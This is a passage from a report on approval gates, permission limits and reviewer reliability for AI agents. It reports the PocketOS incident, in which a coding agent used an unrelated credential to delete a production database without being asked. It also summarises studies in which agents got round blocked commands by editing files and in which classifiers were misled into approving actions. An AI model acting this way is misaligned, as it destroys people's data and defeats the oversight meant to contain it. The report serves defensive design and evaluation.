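The application itself could probably catch this kind of error, although Sohail and Haider claim that only BAL's clarification and confirmation steps can. It could ask for a second detail, such as the order number or email address, and refuse the change if the two details belong to different people. Clarification can miss the error because it starts only when the search finds more than one match. If a colleague had entered the right client as "Jonathan" and the search found only a different client named John, BAL would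 update that client's record without asking. Confirmation would help if the screen showed enough detail to tell the two clients apart and the user read it.

### How far to trust the results

The system did each task only once with the checks on and once with them off, so the two wrong records are weak evidence. If BAL had no effect on such errors and two occurred in 50 runs, both would fall among the 25 runs without the checks about a quarter of the time. A system that took no unsafe action in 25 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 11%. Sohail and Haider argue that repetition adds little for the permission filter and the workspace restriction, because code enforces them whatever the model outputs. That is right if the code has no bugs, but it doesn't apply to clarification, which worked in three of the four ambiguous cases.

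Sohail and Haider also tested their own system, in one application with six actions, and chose many of the tasks to provoke the failures that BAL is meant to prevent. The rate of two unsafe actions in 25 therefore doesn't predict what would happen in ordinary use. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, because a safe result is more convincing with a weak model. But a current model might ask which John the user means even without BAL, which would shrink the difference between the two settings. Because they turned the three checks off together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

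The comparison with manual work is the weakest part. BAL took about 6 seconds for each ordinary action, against 81 seconds for a person, which gives the claimed speedup of 13.5 times. But the 81 seconds come from industry figures, not from people doing the tasks, and the comparison assumes that people finish every task without a mistake.

The design is more persuasive than the test results, since most of it is ordinary access control that would make sense without a test. But it does take work, and one contract with missing default values caused five failures in a row before the developers corrected it.

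### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses, had written its AI agent's limits only into instructions. The agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. About 30 hours later, the company's founder, Crane, published a detailed account in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

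The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's software. The agent later quoted an instruction against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but that instruction mentioned only commands in Git, a tool for managing code, so read literally it didn't cover a storage volume.

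The agent needed a Railway credential to delete the volume, and it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

A single request then deleted PocketOS's volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds. Railway delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, but it carried out those made through its API, the interface for programs, at once and without confirmation. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an earlier thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replies that the 48-hour window covers only the website.

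According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

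Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the data of the past few months. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the data was restored, "apparently in full". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the customer has all its data back and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both say the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Techzine's version matches Crane's first post, from before the recovery, so a full or nearly full recovery seems more likely. PocketOS was still disrupted for more than a day.

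The cause is also partly disputed. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS had given the agent access to Railway, and that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane, who is closer to the events, contradicts both points in his post. But Futurism cautions that he relies heavily on the agent's own explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what led to the command. The facts about the token, the command and the missing confirmation don't depend on that explanation.

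| Point in the chain | What was missing | Control that could have stopped the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can send commands to any service | A narrow list of tools | Tools for the staging task only, and no general command line |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | Protection for stored credentials | A separate store for credentials that the agent can't read |
| The token works for the whole account | A narrow credential | A token that can change domains and nothing else |
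| The API deletes the volume at once | A check in the system of record | Approval by a person through a separate channel, or a delay |
| The backups go with the volume | A separate copy within PocketOS's reach | Backups that the same credential can't delete |

An analysis for lawyers on Mondaq lists most of the same failures and adds that the agent's own settings should have required a person's approval for destructive commands. Abdelwahab states that the deletion request carried a valid token and that Railway's API treated it like any other valid request, although the Mondaq analysis calls it "unauthenticated". As with the wrong John, the action was wrong even though the permission was valid.

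A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane complains that Railway's tokens had no useful limits, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice clear. The project tokens he describes can be restricted to a single environment. If PocketOS needed its token to manage domains in the live environment, a token for that environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. The token also needed a limit on the kinds of action it could perform.

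Some kinds of confirmation would also have failed. Crane suggests that a person should have to type the volume's name, or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name makes a distracted person stop and think, but an agent can type it as easily as it sent the command. A text message to Crane's phone would have worked if the agent couldn't read his messages. A delay would also have worked, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes and could have cancelled the deletion.

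Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for AI tools, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of functions, and claims that an agent using it cannot go rogue. This connection would have prevented the search for a token, but an agent can still use a permitted function on the wrong target. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a later case in which Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it mistook for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data.

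### Testing the limits before launch

Before the refund agent goes live, the retailer should try to break each limit in a copy of the system, using test cards. The tester should first ask the agent to exceed the limit in an ordinary customer message, then bypass the model and send the checking layer the call the model would have produced. For limits that belong in the payment system, she should also send the call straight there with a test copy of the credential. The direct calls matter more, because if the agent declines to refund $900 because of its prompt, the limit is never tested.

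| Test (invented figures) | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Forbidden action: change a customer's stored address with the agent's credential | The customer database refuses, and the log names the agent |
| One cent over the ceiling: refund $100.00, then $100.01 on another order | The first refund goes through; the second waits for a clerk and no money moves |
| Split payment: claim $240 on one order as three refunds of $80 | The first goes through; the second would bring the order to $160, so it waits, and so does the third |
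| Expired credential: send a $40 refund 16 minutes after the credential was issued | The payment system refuses |
| Duplicate name: "Maria Lopez" asks for a refund without an order number, and two customers have that name | The agent asks for the order number and pays nothing |

Testing the ceiling often reveals simple mistakes, such as a program that rounds $100.01 down to $100 before comparing it with the limit. For the split payment, the tester should also send two of the refunds in the same second and check that only one goes through. For the expired credential, she should change the end date of the agent's 90-day authority to yesterday and check that the software can't simply renew the credential.

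The first four tests depend on fixed code, so a few attempts by each route are enough. The duplicate-name test depends partly on the model, so it needs many more. Even if the agent asks for the order number in all 50 attempts, it might still pay the wrong customer in up to about 6% of such cases. The tester should also send a direct call that tries to refund one Maria's order from the other Maria's case. The refund function should refuse it because the order doesn't belong to the customer whose case is open.

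After each test, she should check the payment system, because the agent's own report isn't reliable, as the user with three Johns found out. She should also send an ordinary $40 refund and make sure it arrives, since a system that refuses everything would pass most of the other tests. The retailer should repeat all the tests whenever it adds a tool, replaces a credential or changes a limit, and whenever the vendor updates the model.

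## Deciding which actions need approval

When the tester asks the refund agent for $100.01, the checking layer holds the refund for a clerk to approve. When she tries to change a customer's address with the agent's credential, the database rejects the change. The company has to decide for each limit whether to hold an action for approval or block it. Approval requests take up staff time, and people who get too many start to click "approve" without reading. If too few actions need approval, serious mistakes go through.

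### Refuse, allow or ask

Huang and Zhou describe a software approval gate that first looks for a rule against an action and refuses the action if it finds one. Otherwise, it looks for a rule that allows the action. If neither kind of rule applies, the gate asks a person.

The order in which the software checks rules matters when two rules apply to the same action. Suppose the invented refund desk has one rule that allows refunds up to $100 and another that refuses any refund to a card other than the one used to pay. A customer asks for $40 on a different card. The software checks refusals first, so the agent can't issue the refund. If the software checked the $100 rule first and stopped there, the refund would go through. A clerk can still issue it once she has found out why the customer needs the money on another card.

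Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing such rules, also puts refusals first but differs in how it treats actions that no rule covers. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar refuses any action that no rule permits and has no option to ask a person. Sending every uncovered action to a person keeps work moving, but sooner or later a clerk will approve something that nobody meant the agent to do, such as closing a customer's account. Refusing every uncovered action stops the agent whenever the rules have a gap. A sensible compromise is to refuse kinds of action that aren't on the agent's list, and to ask about listed actions that go beyond what the agent may do alone. The refund agent would then ask about a $300 refund but could never close an account.

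Written limits and the code that enforces them can also differ slightly. AWS's example describes a refund tool limited to "$500 or less", but the rule only allows amounts under $500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500.

### Reasons to ask

Companies mostly use five reasons for sending an action to a person.

| Reason to ask | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is large | Single costly mistakes | Split payments; actions without a price, such as deleting a record |
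| The action is hard to reverse | Mistakes that nobody can correct later | Taken literally, it covers every payment and every email |
| The recipient is unfamiliar | Payments to thieves; a supplier's changed bank details | Mistakes with known customers; a thief who builds up a history with small orders |
| The action touches sensitive data | Leaks, which no later action can undo | Data that nobody has labelled as sensitive |
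| The model is unsure | Odd or ambiguous cases | Confident mistakes |

Fixed code can check the first four using the proposed call and the company's own records. These checks work better in combination, because a large refund to a regular customer's card is worrying for a different reason than a small refund to an unknown account.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a design for agents that operate Kubernetes, software that companies use to run programs across many servers. Under this design, an agent needs a person's approval to combine three abilities in one session: reading untrusted text, reaching sensitive data or powerful functions, and sending something out or changing something. Drawing on an observation by Simon Willison and on Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", Podala Narasimha argues that serious harm usually requires all three.

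The refund agent does all three in every case, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays them. A strict application of the rule would send all 10,000 requests to clerks. The retailer instead narrows two of the three by limiting the agent's data and recipients. A customer can still get an undeserved refund by sending a malicious message, but can't get another customer's money.

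### Why confidence alone is a poor trigger

Using a model's uncertainty to trigger human approval is appealing because it seems to direct people's attention to the cases that need it. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example from SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. An agent may approve a routine renewal on its own if its confidence score is at least 0.92 and the household's income hasn't changed. A second rule forbids it to approve any case where the income has changed, whatever the score.

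The second rule, about income, is the more reliable of the two. AWS gives no basis for the figure of 0.92, which means little until a company has compared scores with outcomes. The income rule, like the agent's per-action ceiling, still applies when the model is confident but wrong. A message that tricks the model into paying may well raise its confidence too.

Even a perfectly accurate confidence score would be a poor trigger for approval on its own, because it doesn't measure the cost of a mistake. If the agent is 92% sure of a $40 refund, the expected loss is 8% of $40, or $3.20. If it is 99% sure of a $900 refund, the expected loss is $9. With a 95% confidence threshold, a clerk would review the $40 refund, while the agent would pay the $900 refund without review despite its larger expected loss.

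An agent's uncertainty is still somewhat informative. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's finding that agents check in with their users more often as tasks become more complex. A company can use a low confidence score as a reason to send a case to a person, but a high score shouldn't release a case that another rule has held.

### The break-even threshold

For actions with a price, a company can calculate when a review is worth its cost. Review pays when

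p × q × L × (1 − r) > c

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, and q is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. L is the loss if a wrong action goes through, r is the share of that loss the company would recover afterwards anyway, and c is the cost of one review. The left side is the average saving from a review. Solving for L gives the approval threshold:

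L > c ÷ (p × q × (1 − r))

Suppose 2% of the refund agent's proposals are wrong, and a clerk who earns $40 an hour spends six minutes reviewing each proposal, which costs $4. She catches half of the wrong ones, and the retailer never recovers money it has paid out. The threshold, at which review costs as much as it saves, is then a refund of $4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5), or $400. Among 100 proposed refunds of $400, two are wrong and the clerk stops one of them, which saves $400, the same amount it costs to review all 100.

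| Catch rate (q) | Share recovered (r) | Approval threshold (invented desk) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | $400 |
| 13.6% | 0% | About $1,470 |
| 50% | 75% | $1,600 |

The middle row uses a much lower catch rate, and the next section covers how often reviewers really catch errors. On cost alone, the worse the reviewers are, the fewer actions the company should send them, because a $4 review that stops almost nothing is a waste of money. But the wrong refunds still go out, so a company with such reviewers needs to improve them or lower the agent's ceiling.

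The last row shows that a good way of undoing actions can replace many approvals. But the share recovered has to be calculated across all mistakes, including those nobody notices. If the retailer gets back 90% of the money from each wrong refund it finds, but finds only half of them, r is 45% and the threshold is about $730.

The threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of p. Suppose a supervisor carefully rechecks 300 proposed refunds and finds six wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 4.3%, which would put the threshold between roughly $1,100 and $190. A company that has just installed an agent therefore can't set the threshold precisely and should recalculate it as results come in.

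### The size of the queue

Under the retailer's provisional rule, a clerk must approve every refund from $100 to $500. That makes 1,800 requests a month, or 60 a day. At six minutes each, they take six hours a day, most of one clerk's working time. If a sale brings in 100 requests in one day, the clerk needs ten hours to review them, and some customers wait until the next day.

These reviews cost $7,200 a month. The requests total $396,000, of which 2% is wrong, and catching half of that saves $3,960. On these figures the retailer loses $3,240 a month by reviewing them.

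With a threshold of $400, the queue would nearly disappear. If 150 of the 1,800 requests are for more than $400 (another invented figure), the clerk would review five a day, which would take half an hour. But the agent would pay the other 1,650 without approval. If these average $199, its expected spending would rise from about $10,700 to $21,600 a day, so the retailer would have to raise the daily cap of $15,000. A faulty agent limited to 60 refunds an hour could lose $24,000 in its first hour instead of $6,000.

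### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures only the average financial effect on the company. It leaves out the delay for a customer who waits a day for a refund because it is in the queue. It also assumes that the clerk never stops a correct refund. Of every 100 proposals, 98 are correct, and if the clerk stops 1% of those, she blocks about one correct refund for each wrong one she catches.

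Reviews also deter false claims. The 2% error rate comes from a desk where clerks read every claim above $100. Once customers learn that nobody reads a claim for $390, some will probably start sending false ones, and p will rise. A company can't see this effect in its past records.

Decisions that a law or contract reserves for a person stay with a person, even if the review costs more than it saves.

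Rare large losses are the most serious omission. The formula can count a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 billion as $2,000, but nobody can reliably estimate such a small chance, and a company that takes p and L from six ordinary months will leave the disaster out. For any action that could cause a loss it couldn't absorb, the company should consider the worst case rather than the average, and either require approval or refuse the action.

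These omissions are reasons for the retailer to keep the $100 threshold for now. By this calculation, keeping it costs $3,240 a month, in return for a smaller loss from any fault, some deterrence and a better estimate of p. A manager may think that is too much, but she has a specific figure to weigh against the benefits.

### What the approver sees and what the consent covers

An approver needs to see the exact action and its effect. A screen that says "Refund $300 to the Visa card that paid for this order" and shows the price, the delivery date, the customer's photograph and the total she will have received on the order is better than one that says only "The agent wants to issue a refund. Approve?" In Podala Narasimha's design, the checking layer pauses the call and shows who asked for it, the reason, the exact values and a dry run, which lists what the call would change.

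The approval should then cover only that action. Podala Narasimha ties it to the call with a hash, a short code that software computes from the tool's name and the values in the call. If a clerk approves a refund of $300 and the agent then sends one for $3,000, the codes don't match and the layer blocks the refund. The hash doesn't include the agent's explanation, so rewording it doesn't change the code.

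A hash doesn't stop the agent from sending the same $300 refund twice, because both calls produce the same code. So the layer has to mark each approval as used. A colleague may also refund the customer by phone while the request waits, and the same call would then pay her twice. For this reason, Podala Narasimha's approvals also expire, and the payment system should check the order's total again before it pays. At the refund desk, an approval could last until the end of the working day.

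The approver must have the authority, time and information to refuse. Separation of duties also means the approver cannot be the employee the agent is working for.

The company also has to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers an approval request. IMDA's default of refusing the action is right for payments, but the retailer shouldn't tell the customer that it has refused her claim just because no clerk was available. The agent can withhold payment, pass the request to a second clerk after four hours and tell the customer that the decision needs more time. For a few protective actions, the safer default is to go ahead. If an agent detects a break-in and asks to suspend an account for an hour, a wrong suspension does less harm than waiting overnight for approval.

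### Different rules for tests and live systems

Whether an action needs approval may also depend on the environment it runs in. Podala Narasimha sorts an agent's tools by what they can do and sets a rule for each of three environments: development (where programmers try things out), staging, and production (the live system).

| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
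| Observe: read records and logs | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| Propose: draft a change or do a dry run | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent alone, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act: change something | Agent alone | Agent acts and notifies a person | Approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Approval | Approval | Refused |

For the "propose" row, Podala Narasimha wants every tool that changes something to have a counterpart that only drafts the change, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed edit that a person has to accept. The agent can prepare any number of these, and each has a history and can be undone. It then needs immediate approval only for urgent changes to the live system. In the paper's example, an online checkout starts to fail, the agent proposes restarting it, and the engineer on duty approves that one restart.

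It is sensible to block deletions in production instead of asking a person to approve them, because they are rarely needed and a tired engineer might say yes. The rules in the table would have blocked a deletion like the one at PocketOS, provided the software identified the environment from the deletion's target and not from the agent's guess.

The paper reports no measurements, and its sample code doesn't quite match its table. The code permits restarts in production with approval but has no rule for restarts in development, so it blocks them even though the table allows them. It also records "ask" as "allow" plus a second field for approval, so a program that read only the first field would run the action without approval. A company would find both problems by testing an example from every cell of the table.

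Podala Narasimha also concedes that rules can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. A restart may stay within every limit and still make things worse, and only the engineer who reads the request can notice that.

### Approving a plan or each step

Some tasks involve so many actions that approving each one is impractical. Bengio and colleagues list reviewing plans before execution as one way to spare people constant approvals. Whether this works depends on how much the plan specifies in advance.

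Suppose the retailer recalls a lamp and the agent has to refund 120 customers $60 each. Reviewing the refunds one by one takes 12 hours. By the formula, each review saves an average of $0.60 and costs $4. A clerk could instead review the complete list in half an hour, for $20. If there is a 2% chance that the whole list is wrong, and she would notice half the time, this saves an average of $72. Reviewing the list also makes the likely mistake, that the agent searched for the wrong model number, easier to catch. Each refund would seem fine on its own because it would go to a real customer with a real order, but the clerk would see the wrong model number 120 times in the list.

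The agent should look up the affected customers first, and ask the clerk for approval once it knows the recipients, the amounts and the total. If she approves "Find the affected customers and refund them" before then, she consents to a list that doesn't exist yet. Her approval should cover only the finished list, so the agent has to ask again if it wants to add a customer or change an amount.

Plan approval suits work whose steps don't depend on each other's results. When an agent repairs a failing server, it can't choose the third step until it has the results of the first two, so a plan written beforehand is mostly a guess. For such work, it is better to approve each risky step as it comes up. The two methods also combine well. The clerk could approve the recall list as a whole but separately review the entry for one hotel that bought 15 lamps and is due $900.

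### Approval in current products

Most platforms for building agents offer a way to require approval, but they differ in who gives it and what it covers. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a developer turns on confirmation for individual functions. When the agent wants to call one, Bedrock returns the function, its parameter values and a unique ID, and the company's application asks its user to confirm or deny the call. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends this as a defence against instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

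That defence works if the user is an employee, but a customer of the refund desk may have written the hidden instructions herself. The retailer would do better with Bedrock's other method, return of control, which sends the proposed call to the company's own program. The program can show the call to a clerk, who can correct the amount before it runs.

New customers have been unable to choose either version since 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, which lists AgentCore as the replacement. In AgentCore, developers can define a special tool that pauses the agent until the company's program answers. AgentCore also checks each call against Cedar rules outside the agent's own code, a feature that became generally available in March (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Cedar can only permit or refuse a call,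 so a note in the SNAP example is wrong that the rule about changed income sends the case to a human reviewer. The company still has to build the step that puts the case in a caseworker's queue. AWS suggests using its workflow service, Step Functions, which can pause until a person approves.

Microsoft is adding a simpler switch to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The switch will let an agent's builder require approval for a particular tool, regardless of the agent's instructions. The person who gets the request will be able to approve it, deny it or approve the tool for the session. Microsoft's roadmap entry of 1 September listed the feature as in development and due that month (Microsoft, 2026).

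The switch covers the whole tool, so a $40 refund would wait for approval along with a $400 one. The retailer could avoid this by building two refund tools, one that accepts up to $100 without approval and one for larger amounts that always requires it. "Approve for the session" is riskier, because a clerk who chooses it for a $120 refund has presumably also approved any refunds the agent sends later in that session, without seeing them.

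Copilot Studio's agent flows, which follow a fixed sequence of steps, allow finer rules. Onuorah, a product manager at Microsoft, describes multistage approvals, using an insurance claim as an example. Microsoft says conditions can approve or reject a request or skip a stage, so small refunds could bypass the clerk. A flow can also pause and email a reviewer for missing information, which would suit a claim that lacks a photograph. A builder can assign a stage to an AI model, which may be a useful check, but the company shouldn't count the model's approval as a person's.

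Creatio, which sells business software, lets its customers choose who approves an agent's action. The approver can be the user who is chatting with the agent or somebody else. By default, the request goes to somebody else, which is what the refund desk needs.

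## Making sure approvers catch errors

The $400 approval threshold for the hypothetical refund desk is based on the assumption that a clerk stops half of the wrong refunds she reviews. Real catch rates may be much lower, partly because of approval fatigue, in which people who get many routine requests stop reading them closely and click "approve" out of habit. In a recent experiment with a coding agent, people stopped only about one dangerous command in seven.

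### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In its auto mode, a separate model called a classifier decides instead, blocking proposed actions that it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with human approval.

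A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, which they did in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

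Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had reviewed the commands the classifier allowed, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers would have caught about 17 of the 116 commands the classifier missed if they had been as good at spotting those as they were at spotting the others. Two reviewers in a row may miss the same cases, so a company can't work out their joint catch rate from their separate ones.

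Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, since those who get through 50 requests may be quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how it decided which testers saw the command early and which saw it late. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed so many.

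### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate is weak evidence of how carefully they read the requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% deserved refusal.

A more informative figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do push back in some circumstances. A plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, while a permission request may show only one line of code from the middle of it. But people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they have noticed a danger.

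Users also find ways to avoid approval requests. Of Claude Code's users, 62% have either turned off permission checks or set the program to run shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had set the company's coding agent, Codex, to allow every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. A company that requires too many approvals may therefore end up with fewer reviews than if it had required approval for fewer actions.

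Anthropic separately compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

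This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions were not randomly assigned. Programmers may choose manual approval when they work on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. The flagging may also distort the comparison. If the safety system flagged twice as many harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall by nearly half, even if auto mode prevented no harm. The grading also depends on a model's judgement of the harm and the user's wishes.

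### How far the experiment applies to other work

The experiment's main result is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a vendor testing its own product. The test also suited the classifier, which Anthropic built to block clearly dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the report on the experiment doesn't include how many harmless commands this one would have blocked.

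The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, who would have to repair the damage. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Clerks at a refund desk might do better or worse. They know the returns policy and can compare a claim with the order and the photograph, but a wrong refund is seldom as obvious as a command that deletes a database. The 13.6% is therefore a reason for a company to measure its own catch rate rather than assume it would be the same.

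Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment, because the testers approved one request after another while trying to get something else done, whereas an engineer who reviews one database change a week can give it her full attention.

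The company has nevertheless continued to extend auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode where it is available. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Automated reviewers on harder cases

Automated reviewers do much worse when the danger is less obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier reviewing them missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

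Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of an agent's unauthorised changes (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks were deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those through.

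This is partly because many of the changes never reached the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because programmers can review those edits later. Such edits made up more than a third of the changes in the test. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did receive and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

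*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different weakness. A short command can run a long program, and the command's text doesn't show what the program will do. For example, depending on a settings file, a command to clear temporary files may delete only those files in one project but all the source code in another. The researchers ran auto mode on 682 tasks with various risks, and on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file.

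| Test of auto mode | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Missed 11% |
| Anthropic's earlier test | 52 real actions that went too far | Missed 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions beyond the scope of a vague request | Missed 81% |
| Wu and colleagues, various risks | 682 tasks | Harm in 14.8% of tasks, against 19.7% without approval |
| Wu and colleagues, harm hidden in a tool | 102 tasks | Harm in 62.7% of tasks, against 71.6% without approval |

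The last two results count harm across all tasks, including those where the agent never tried anything harmful, so they aren't miss rates. They also reflect the design of auto mode more than Anthropic's models, because Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The runs without approval ran the agent inside a different program, which may explain some of the gap.

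The miss rates differ mainly because the cases were different. In the experiment, the danger was plain from the text of the command. All 52 actions in the earlier test had been noticeable enough that someone at Anthropic refused or flagged them. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that left the boundary unclear, and they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's.

Anthropic's account of its classifier's misses fits this explanation. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. The test by Ji and colleagues consisted almost entirely of such problems.

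These results show that a company can't apply a vendor's miss rate to its own work. They don't show that people would do better on the hard cases, because nobody tested people on them. Suppose a manager at the refund desk writes "refund everyone affected by Tuesday's late delivery", and the agent includes customers whose parcels came on time. Each refund is an ordinary $40 payment, so a reviewer can only detect the mistake by comparing the list with the delivery records. Access to those records therefore matters more than how suspicious the reviewer is.

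Results from Wu and colleagues' system support this point. Before the approving model decides, the system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed. If the approver refuses, the system restores the copy. On the tasks with hidden harm, adding the report reduced harmful outcomes from 17.6% to 7.8% for the same approving model. On otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless, it reduced false alarms from 61.8% to 1%. The researchers were testing their own system and ran each task once, but the drop in false alarms is too large to be chance.

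### What vendors report about interruptions

Vendors of other coding agents have published figures on their automatic reviewers, but mostly on how rarely the reviewers interrupt people. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the classifier at Cursor, a code editor company, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks an action, the agent gets an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats have any interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked.

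Cursor's classifier can open the files that a command would run, which should help it catch some hidden dangers. Its developers tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from employees' work and on invented cases, such as an agent reading secrets. They don't report how many dangerous actions it missed, so a block rate of 4% could mean that few actions were dangerous or that the classifier let many dangerous ones through.

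Trębacz and colleagues report both kinds of figure for Codex. In a typical set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay within the limits of an isolated workspace and need no review. An automatic reviewer checks the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. The agent stops to ask a person after three of those denials. In a separate test on artificial cases of an agent overstepping its task, the reviewer denied 90.3%. OpenAI's researchers warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, because testers misled it into approving some commands.

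### When more review makes a system less safe

If reviewers tire, each routine request uses up attention that a dangerous one may need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. The reviewer's reliability, or chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many actions she has already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number she can do before she begins to tire. After that, her reliability falls by s with each review until it reaches a minimum, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer stops every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th on.

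Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a cut-off score ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. The safest cut-off is between the extremes, because a high one lets dangerous actions with low scores run without review, while a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that she tires and approves dangerous ones.

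| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
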